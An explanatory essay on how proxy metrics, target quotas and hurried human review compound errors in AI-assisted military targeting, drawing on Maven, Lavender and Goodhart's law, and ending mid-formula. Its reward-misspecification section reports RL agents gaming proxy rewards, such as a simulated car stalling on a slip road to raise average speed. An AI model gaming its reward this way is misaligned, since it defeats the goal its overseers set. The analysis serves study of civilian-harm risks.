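# Proxy Objectives and Specification Failures in Military Decision-Support AI

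## How decision-support systems enter military targeting

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information and recommends actions to a person who decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always yields the same answer. Developers train newer systems on large volumes of data, from which the software extracts statistical patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. Several militaries now use these systems to find, rank and propose targets, while officers keep the formal decision to strike.

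The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that US forces use to combine sensor data, intelligence and AI outputs for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and Google left a year later after its employees protested, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Pentagon official said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

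Two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, are prominent in public debate. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures in Gaza for attack, and intelligence staff review its recommendations. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military disputes that account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

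### The targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing targets, prioritizing them and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, divides the work into six phases that staff often carry out in parallel. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national doctrines into four phases, but both versions follow much the same path from setting aims to assessing results.

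Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from firing ballistic missiles at a port. The targeting cycle begins with that aim and the limits the commander sets on how to pursue it. At this stage, staff also choose the measures they will later use to judge success.

The next step is target development, in which analysts study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, radars, command links and roads. They estimate how much each part contributes, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how exposed it is to attack. Then they open an electronic folder on each candidate target for the intelligence, aimpoints and legal information. Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place for attack. Allies differ slightly on what may count as a target. NATO includes areas and groups of people, and the United States has entered a formal reservation because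 its own definition is narrower.

Staff then check the candidates. In target vetting, analysts check that the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate and current. In validation, a board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Validation is standard, but vetting by the wider intelligence agencies is optional under the 2018 doctrine. Commanders request it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or that may serve civilian as well as military purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that the agencies have limited capacity, so vetting every target would leave less attention for the riskiest ones. An unfavourable answer from the agencies does not bar the commander from striking. Targets that the agencies do not vet therefore depend heavily on the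 original file. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, but it protects them only if someone keeps it current.

Once a target is on the list, specialists calculate which weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage, and they estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list. Units plan and carry out the strikes, and before firing they should confirm that the target is at the location recorded in its file and still matters to the aim. The cycle ends after the strike with battle damage assessment, in which assessors examine what the weapons hit, the physical damage, whether the target still functions, and what has changed in the larger system. This phase also includes any assessment of civilian harm.

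Targets are classed as deliberate or dynamic, depending on how much time staff have to plan. Staff plan deliberate targets from files, sometimes months ahead, and either schedule a strike or hold the target on call. Dynamic targets turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a moving launcher spotted by a drone crew. The work then shrinks to a quick sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that one aircraft can sometimes complete almost alone. Under the doctrine, staff should apply the same general rigour in both cases, though they may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it. For a few time-sensitive targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may knowingly accept more risk to strike sooner.

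Errors in dynamic targeting may therefore come from thin evidence, while errors in deliberate targeting may come from evidence that was sound when an analyst filed it but has since become outdated. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, tentatively traces the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to faulty historical data.

### Where AI enters

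Blanchard and Bruun judge that using AI to set a commander's aims is still more aspiration than reality, but that militaries already use it, or soon will, to identify targets, carry out strikes and assess the results. AI tools differ so much from each other that Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want to drop the umbrella term from the debate altogether. They argue that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another.

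Project Maven started with object detection. Developers train a computer-vision model on images in which people have labelled the tanks, ships or launchers, and the model then marks similar objects in new satellite or drone imagery and gives each a score. Maven displays a yellow box around the object, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Automated detection is attractive because of the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

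Software is also used to score people from communications data. Analysts assemble a "pattern of life" for each person from sources such as phone records and movements, and the software flags those whose pattern correlates with that of people already under suspicion. An analyst can check whether an object labeled as a tank is one by looking at the image, but can't see from a phone record whether someone belongs to an armed group. The people whose data the software derives its pattern from may themselves only be suspected members. Location data can also be used to track people once they are on a list. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that an Israeli system called Where's Daddy? alerts its operators when a chosen person's phone arrives at a given place.

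Data fusion combines many sources on one map. The version of Maven that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff once spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Analysts who used to carry printouts between terminals now have a single screen, which saves much labour. But the single screen may also make it harder to tell how many independent sources support a given symbol on the map.

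Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, sit on top of these layers. They answer questions in ordinary language, summarise documents, find patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. In early 2026 Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this work, though the Pentagon has since moved to exclude the company's models after a dispute over permitted uses. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day during the 38-day air war against Iran, though that count does not show how much of the text concerned targets. The characteristic error of these models, unlike a wrong box on a photograph, is a fluent summary that omits the one report that contradicted the rest.

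Finally, software matches weapons to targets. A user selects a detected object, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. Militaries also have AI tools for estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of strikes, according to RUSI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that one system now does work that once took eight or nine.

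Decision-support systems differ in principle from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. When a decision-support system labels a civilian as a fighter, harm follows only if a person accepts the label and acts on it. In practice the difference can be small. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode and an automatic one, so a setting determines which category it belongs to. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company in 2026 that parts of its platform can run automatically to the point where a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. Whether the software is only supporting a decision then depends mostly on what that person knows when approving the target and how long he or she has to think.

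### What the systems are for

The goal of military targeting is to strike lawful targets of military value with as little civilian harm as possible. The law of war expresses this goal as three duties, codified in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but they accept the core of all three duties as customary law.

Under the duty of distinction, attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The duty of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians,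 and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

None of these reduces easily to a number. Membership in an armed group is a matter of fact, but often nobody learns whether a particular man belonged, even after he is dead. Proportionality compares civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. What was feasible depends partly on how much time the staff had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede, in discussing casualty estimates, that a "mechanistic or numeric process" cannot by itself settle whether to strike.

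### Proxy objectives and the levels at which people set them

Militaries and their contractors still need a measurable goal to build towards. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people or software optimise in place of the actual goal. For example, schools that work to raise exam pass rates are pursuing a proxy for education, which usually works well enough.

Specification failure is harm that arises because a system or organisation met its stated objective and the objective was wrong or incomplete. For example, if a call centre rewards short calls, some agents will shorten them by hanging up on customers with difficult problems. A search for a malfunction would miss the cause, because nothing in the call centre has broken down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn of a military version of this. If planners state the desired effect badly, a mission can go as planned, with the right target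 hit on time, and still not achieve the objective.

The remaining terms concern the person who reviews the output. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to doubt, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Blanchard and Bruun define it more broadly as trusting automated outputs above one's own critical judgement. The narrower definition is more useful for assigning causes. If the screen showed nothing that conflicted with the recommendation, the fault lies in the data or the design, and a more vigilant reviewer would not have helped.

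Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects machine output they should have accepted. For example, a commuter ignores the route planner after one bad detour and drives into a traffic jam it had correctly predicted. In targeting, this error can also leave civilians unprotected, for instance if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is in civilian use.

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force plans and carries out operations, and it sets the time available for each decision. If a reviewer's workload rises from four targets an hour to twelve, the time for each falls from fifteen minutes to five. Software can free up time by doing the clerical work. Commanders can then leave that time to reviewers or raise the tempo by giving them more targets.

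People set objectives for a targeting system at three levels, and a proxy can enter at any of them.

At the model level, the objective is the training target. Developers adjust a detector until its outputs match human-supplied labels as closely as possible. If annotators marked every lorry of a certain shape as a launcher, a detector that does the same will score perfectly. The training target reflects military value and the presence of civilians only if someone has included them.

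At the user level, the threshold and the ranking set the objective. The threshold is the score above which the system or its users treat an item as a target. In an invented example, a detector scores 1,000 vehicles in a day, of which 100 are launchers. With the threshold at 0.9, it flags 60 vehicles, of which 54 are launchers. Precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly identified, is 90 percent, while recall, the share of true items that the system flags, is 54 percent. With the threshold at 0.6, it flags 150 vehicles, of which 90 are launchers, so recall rises to 90 percent and precision falls to 60 percent. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the number of wrongly flagged vehicles from 6 to 60 without any change to the model. Ranking has a similar effect, because a list that puts the quickest strikes first directs attention to targets that are convenient to hit.

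At the organisation level, the objective is the output for which a force rewards its staff, which might be targets nominated per day or minutes from detection to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution against "simply servicing a list of targets", so the people who write doctrine know the danger, but public praise often favours such counts. Harper reports that at a conference in September 2026, Stanley presented Maven's contribution to the Iran campaign as a count of targets struck and the days it took. A conference speech is weak evidence of how officers earn promotion, but it indicates what senior officials regard as success. Such a measure can also change the settings at lower levels. In the example above, an officer who has to nominate 100 targets a day cannot do so at a threshold of 0.9, which flags only 60 vehicles. A threshold of 0.6 flags 150, which is enough, but 60 of those are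 not launchers.

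## Theory of how a wrong objective and a hurried reviewer compound each other

An officer who lowers a detector's threshold to meet a daily quota sends reviewers more wrongly flagged vehicles and leaves them less time to check each one. A poorly chosen objective can therefore increase errors and weaken the check on them at the same time. Theorists have mostly studied these effects separately. Economists and computer scientists have asked what happens when people or software optimise a proxy, while psychologists have asked why people who supervise machines miss the machines' mistakes.

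### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His remark, now known as Goodhart's law, has since been applied to proxies in general. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. The paper does not discuss targeting, so the military examples below are hypothetical.

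In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores selects for large errors as well as real merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose software scores buildings for military value, and real differences and random errors both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the spread of scores. A building that scores 40 points above average is then, on average, only 20 points above it in true value. Staff can correct for this by discounting high scores, and the top-scoring building still has the highest expected military value. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* therefore objects that this variant is only the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong.

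The extremal variant arises when a proxy is used to select from cases unlike those it was checked on. Intelligence staff might find, correctly, that among their usual suspects, people who phone known fighters more often are more likely to be fighters themselves. If software then ranks a whole city by the number of such calls, the top of the list may include a pharmacist and the owner of a phone-repair shop, because they talk to so many people.

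The damage from optimising a wrong objective depends on how large its errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. Long tails, where very large errors are rare but not negligible, favour the strong form. On that reasoning, a force can optimise a scoring system's output harder when its errors are frequent but small than when they are rare but very large, such as mistaking a pharmacist for a commander.

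In the causal variant, a measure tracks a goal only because something else drives both, so raising the measure directly does not advance the goal. Intelligence cells with good informants nominate many targets, and strikes on those targets hurt the enemy. If headquarters orders every other cell to match their numbers, it will get more nominations but no new informants. AI developers face a version of this problem with learned scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a scoring model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on the score then yields longer answers that are no better. Thick target folders could mislead a commander in the same way once software can fill them easily.

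In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the measure. An enemy who knows that drones look for launchers can put out inflatable ones, and one who knows that software follows phones can have fighters swap handsets or leave them with relatives. The attacker may only waste a missile on a decoy launcher, but a phone that has changed hands may put a civilian on the target list. In a related case, the incentive comes from one's own side. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "cobra effect", after a story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. An intelligence cell with a quota might similarly resubmit buildings it had already rejected.

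These variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. Discounting high scores helps with random error but not with swapped phones. Dropping the quota removes the cell's reason to resubmit old buildings, though the enemy will keep using decoys.

### Reward misspecification

Computer scientists gave the problem a mathematical form in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adopts the behaviour that earns the most. Designers who cannot write down the true goal supply a proxy reward instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition of what can go wrong. A policy, written π, is a complete way of behaving, and J(π) is the reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

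J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, a change from π to π′ looks like an improvement by the proxy and makes things worse in reality.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no gain on the proxy can leave the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would value that twice as much. In this setting, a proxy can safely omit items as long as together they do not outweigh any single item it includes. A targeting measure that counts destroyed launchers and omits civilian deaths would pass that test only if no number of deaths could outweigh one launcher, but the rule of proportionality presupposes that some number can.

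If every possible policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and corrects a companion result. For a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Restricting what an optimiser may do can therefore make a proxy safer, but the proof does not give designers a way to find a safe one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, because one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no real optimiser would move between them.

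Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often the damage occurs. They trained programs on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five proxies led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of those the fall was sudden as the programs became more capable. One proxy rewarded high average speed on a motorway instead of short journey times. Smaller models let a car merge from the slip road, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but kept that car from completing its journey.

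The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of these cases, so a good record in ordinary use gave little protection against failure. Because the falls were sudden, a targeting measure that works in a pilot at 100 nominations a day may not work at 5,000.

Pan and colleagues sort their faulty proxies into three types, each with a plausible counterpart in targeting. Misweighting would be including expected civilian deaths in a ranking but giving them too little weight. An ontological error would be using the number of targets destroyed to measure how much the enemy has been weakened. An error of scope would be counting deaths in the target building but not in the flats next door.

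Later work has relaxed the 2022 definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the fact that, in practice, people choose a proxy because they see it correlate with what they want under existing behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that behaviour. They propose penalising a program for straying too far from the original behaviour, with a stronger penalty when the correlation is weaker. The military equivalent would be to trust a measure less as the force moves further from the practice under which the measure was checked. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of a true part and a spurious part. Its appendix gives an example where training lowers true quality even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

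These findings apply only loosely to targeting. The programs in these studies chose actions and received rewards for the consequences. A vehicle detector only learns to match labels, and it cannot change the traffic it observes. If it flags a school bus as a launcher, the likely causes are bad labels or images unlike those in the training set, and an investigator who called this reward hacking would look for the wrong cause.

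The optimising that resembles the experiments happens largely in the organisation around the detector. Officers move thresholds, set quotas and assign reviewers, and they keep whatever raises the count. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) warns that metrics meant to motivate people can distort a system until they undermine its purpose. But an organisation searches far less systematically than a training algorithm, and its members can see what is happening and object. The theorems therefore cannot predict how far a real force will drift, though they do establish that a count which omits civilian harm leaves room for drift.

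### Complacency and automation bias

Militaries expect human reviewers to supply what the count leaves out. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two reasons they may fail to do so. Complacency, the inadequate monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the monitoring for attention. Automation bias occurs when a decision aid is imperfect.

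Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a civilian lorry as a target because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a clinic beside the target because the software raised no alert.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Both experts and novices were prone to these problems. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Ordering an officer to check carefully, or adding a second officer at the same screen, may therefore protect civilians less than it seems to.

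Reliability indirectly makes the problem worse. If the software has been right 200 times in a row, a reviewer who skips a check will almost certainly get away with it, so nothing discourages the habit. In targeting, the habit can survive even when the software is wrong, because the reviewer may never learn who was in the building. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, which reports an experiment on classifying vessels, suggests that busy operators may also stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, since the participants had only one task. But if it is right, a reviewer who learned to trust a detector at a high threshold may keep trusting it after someone lowers the threshold to speed up the work.

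High stakes do not reliably bring vigilance back. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, complacency and bias both tend to increase when workload and consequences are high, and users often decide consciously to rely on a system they know to be imperfect. Such a decision need not be foolish. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer with no bias at all, who checks a draft only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of keeping other work waiting. The reviewer skips every draft whose estimated risk of error falls below

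θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost of delay, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors and K is the loss from an error that escapes. As the queue grows, θ rises and the reviewer checks less. In one of their numerical examples, an increase in the share of risky drafts raises the threshold from about 11 percent to 33 percent, so the reviewer waves through more doubtful work just when there is more of it.

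In their model, an escaped error does damage partly because it comes back to the same team as extra work. A wrong strike may never come back to the person who approved it. If that makes K smaller for the reviewer, the formula implies even less checking. It also follows that inadequate review does not prove automation bias. A reviewer who ignores a contradictory photograph on the screen needs a different remedy from one who had no time to open it.

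However, more automation does not always make judgment worse. Kahn and colleagues note that time limits and workload can reduce automation bias as well as increase it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up, and they argue that a commander close to that limit may do better to hand some tasks to software. In their description of how review should work, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human watches the video, sees no weapon and goes no further. This can happen only if the reviewer has time to watch the video and the video contains evidence against the recommendation.

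People can over-trust a system even when they are not hurried. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on a faulty accounting system. Its managers had far more time than a targeting officer has, and they had substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

### A worked model

A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Let N be the number of targets that software nominates in a day, and d the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer catches. Then

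wrong targets approved = N × (1 − precision) × (1 − d).

The share caught depends on the time available. If t is the number of seconds per target, let

d = 1 − e^(−t/600).

Under this curve, a reviewer catches about 10 percent of errors in one minute, 63 percent in ten minutes and 99.8 percent in an hour. Each extra minute helps less than the one before. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours have 360,000 seconds between them, which they divide equally among the day's targets.

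The model also assumes that precision falls from 95 percent to 90 and then 80 as the list grows, because staff lower the threshold or search areas where real targets are rare.

| Nominations per day | Precision | Time per target | Wrong nominations | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 60 minutes | 5 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 6 minutes | 100 | 45% | 55 |
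| 5,000 | 80% | 72 seconds | 1,000 | 11% | 887 |

Reviewers approve about one wrong target every 80 days at the slowest pace and 887 a day at the fastest. Nominations rise 50-fold between the two, but wrong approvals rise about 70,000-fold, because the number of nominations, N, enters the calculation in three places. First, more nominations mean more errors at any given precision. Second, reaching the higher number lowers the precision, which quadruples the share of nominations that are wrong. Third, the longer list leaves less time for each check, so the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 0.25 percent to 89 percent.

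In this example, haste lets through far more wrong targets than lower precision does. If precision stayed at 95 percent but ten reviewers rushed through 5,000 targets, about 222 wrong ones would pass. If precision fell to 80 percent but every target still received a full hour of review, which would take 500 reviewers, about 2.5 would pass. When both happen together, the drop in precision quadruples the number of wrong targets that pass because of haste.

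Wrong approvals grow fastest, in percentage terms, when the list is short. At 100 nominations a day, a 1 percent increase in the list raises wrong approvals by about 7 percent, even with precision unchanged. At 5,000, the same increase raises them by little more than 1 percent, because review is already catching almost no errors. Adding reviewers therefore prevents a smaller share of wrong approvals as the list grows. Doubling the reviewers cuts wrong approvals from 55 to 30 at 1,000 nominations, but only from 887 to 787 at 5,000. Halving the list of 5,000 cuts them from 887 to 393, even if precision does not recover.

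Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same product of volume, error rate and share of errors undetected to patent offices, courts and journals, where AI lets outsiders submit more material than reviewers can read. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. These institutions cannot easily control what they receive, but a military headquarters can limit its list of nominations because the military produces them itself.

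Naito also points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. In the worked model, reviewers reject about 5 percent of nominations at the slowest pace, 4.5 percent at the middle one and 2.3 percent at the fastest. The rejection rate halves while the true error rate quadruples. A commander who judged the software by how often reviewers overruled it would conclude that it had improved.

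A more accurate detector, with precision of about 98.8 percent, could let ten reviewers receive 5,000 nominations and still approve no more wrong targets than at 1,000. The number of wrong targets approved therefore depends heavily on whether a force uses a better detector to reduce errors at the same output or to justify a longer list.

### Errors in a record that the reviewer shares

So far the model assumes that a reviewer with enough time would find nearly every error. This assumption fails when the nomination and the check rely on the same record. Suppose an old database lists a building as a barracks, but the building is now a school. Software nominates the building from the database, and a reviewer checks the nomination against the same database. The entry matches the nomination because the software took its information from that entry, so studying it for longer will not reveal the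 error.

If 30 percent of wrong nominations rest on such a record, these pass at any speed, and the formula becomes

wrong targets approved = N × (1 − precision) × (0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−t/600)).

Bartolucci and Vivo's equation for errors that survive review has the same form, with a minimum that no amount of checking removes. At 100 nominations a day, shared records raise wrong approvals from 0.01 to 1.5. At 1,000 the rise is from 55 to 68, and at 5,000 it is from 887 to 921. Shared records therefore account for nearly all wrong approvals at the slowest pace but only about 4% at the fastest.

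When reviewers are not rushed, they therefore need a different source to check the target against, such as recent imagery or a report that did not feed into the nomination. More time helps only if they consult one. RUSI tentatively attributes the Minab strike to faulty historical data. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether the people who checked the target had anything else to look at.

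### What the model assumes and what forces could measure

The 600-second constant is invented, but a force could estimate its own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI-written software, proposes planting known faults in the work and recording how many reviewers catch, along with the median review time. Doing this with target folders at several review speeds would trace the curve directly. The US Army has done something comparable for the simpler task of finding targets in sensor images. *NVESD time limited search model* summarises a model of how observers do this under a time limit, which draws on four perception experiments. Catching a wrong nomination probably takes longer than spotting a vehicle, so the Army's numbers would not transfer. Planted errors also test only for mistakes that the testers have thought of.

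Auditors can measure precision where someone can establish the truth. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), they need about 3/q cases in a row without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below q. That means 60 cases for an error rate below 5 percent and 300 for one below 1 percent. Auditors would have to draw the cases at random and at the threshold in use, because a result from a stricter threshold would overstate the system's precision. They could do this for launchers in photographs, but for membership of an armed group they may have no reliable answer to audit against.

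The model treats every wrong nomination as equally hard to catch. But the extra errors from a lower threshold may be obvious, such as a blurred lorry that any analyst would reject at a glance. If so, the model overstates the harm from a longer list. Planting errors at different score levels would test this.

Reviewers also do not divide their time equally or stay equally alert. Those who concentrate on doubtful cases will do better than the model predicts, provided that wrong targets look doubtful. If judgment declines as Wood and Rebera describe, reviewers will do worse towards the end of a ten-hour shift. Software logs could record the time spent on each folder, and catch rates by hour would reveal any fatigue.

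The calculation also leaves out correct targets that reviewers reject. Algorithm aversion would appear in these rejections, and a second review of rejected folders could count them. The calculation also stops at approval, so it doesn't account for mistakes that weapons planners and aircrews may catch before anyone fires.

The 30 percent share is the hardest number to obtain. Testers cannot estimate it by planting errors in folders, because the reviewer's other sources would contradict the planted errors. Investigators would instead have to trace a sample of wrong targets back to the records behind both the nomination and the check. That requires software that logs its sources and a force that investigates enough of its strikes to know which targets were wrong.

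## Performance figures and what they leave out

The worked model used invented numbers. To replace them with real ones, an outsider would need to know a system's precision at the threshold in use, how many targets it nominates each day and how long reviewers spend on each. Armed forces and their contractors rarely publish these figures. They more often publish detection scores, counts of targets and the speed at which software drafts plans, and much of the public argument for the systems relies on such figures.

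### Detection scores

Reports on military AI often give a detector's performance as a single percentage, which can mean several things. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The table below adds accuracy, which is the share of all 1,000 vehicles that the detector classifies correctly. It also adds an idle detector that never flags anything.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Idle detector |
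|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 54 | 90 | 0 |
| Launchers missed | 46 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | undefined |
| Recall | 54% | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 93% | 90% |

The idle detector, which flags nothing, is 90 percent accurate because 90 percent of the vehicles are not launchers. Accuracy also treats a missed launcher and a wrongly flagged lorry as equal errors. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 finds 36 more launchers and wrongly flags 54 more vehicles, so it is worthwhile only if missing a launcher is at least one and a half times as bad as a false flag. How bad a false flag is depends on what happens next. It does almost no harm if an analyst dismisses it in ten seconds, but it may kill people if a missile follows.

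The best-known scores for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its score fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither this article nor a shorter account, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, explains what the 60 percent measures. It could be the share of real objects that the software found, which would leave the software's precision unknown, or the share of its labels that were right, which would mean that about two in five were wrong.

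The comparison with human analysts also leaves out how many images each can examine. Suppose 100 images each show one launcher and an analyst has time to open ten. With a recall of 84 percent, the analyst finds about eight launchers. Software that scans all 100 images with a recall of 60 percent finds 60. A force short of analysts could reasonably prefer the software despite its lower recall, provided that someone checks what it flags.

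The 2024 figures are also old, and there is good reason to think the models have improved. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book traces the history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first models sent to Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so labels flickered on and off and distracted the operators. Special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. Later, after more work with the analysts, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

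In 2022 the models performed poorly with snow and tanks in Ukraine until the companies retrained them on new imagery, sometimes overnight, as Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. These episodes show that developers can fix particular failures quickly, but they don't establish the current error rate. CSIS's 2026 explainer on Maven reports several gains in speed but gives no figure for accuracy.

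Scores also depend on the categories that developers choose. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) about an early case in which the military wanted help telling men, women and children apart. Microsoft found finer distinctions too difficult in footage where an object might be only three pixels wide, so it reduced its model to two classes, people and vehicles. A model that labels every human figure "person" could score perfectly without helping the military make the distinctions it wanted. Manson stresses that this case does not represent today's models.

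Even perfect precision and recall would leave most of the legal questions open. A correctly labelled launcher counts as a success whether it stands in a desert or beside a clinic. A building's outline may not reveal its present use, and a correct label on an old image does not show what is there now. The acceptable error rate also varies by place, but published percentages are seldom reported with a location. Manson reports an argument within the US military that mistakes matter less at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city.

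### Misplaced confidence

A confidence threshold works only if labels with high scores are usually correct. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which they were not (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence.

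Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The failure resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the program met cases unlike those on which it had done well. An officer who set the confidence threshold at 0.9 and expected one label in ten to be wrong might have found that three in four were. Raising the threshold might not have helped, since the program was also confident about its mistakes.

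More varied training data would be the obvious remedy, but it is hard to get. A carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every angle, whereas a military may have years of overhead footage but few pictures of a Russian or Chinese missile from the side. Developers therefore generate synthetic images from real ones, which can add angles and backgrounds. However, the shortage of real images makes it harder to test whether the synthetic ones are realistic.

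Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. Iran's fixed bases may be more exposed than targets at the Ukrainian front, so a recall figure from one war may not predict recall in the next.

### Rare targets

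When targets are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce a list of mostly innocent people. If p is the share of a population who are real targets, r is recall and f is the share of non-targets whom the software wrongly flags, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

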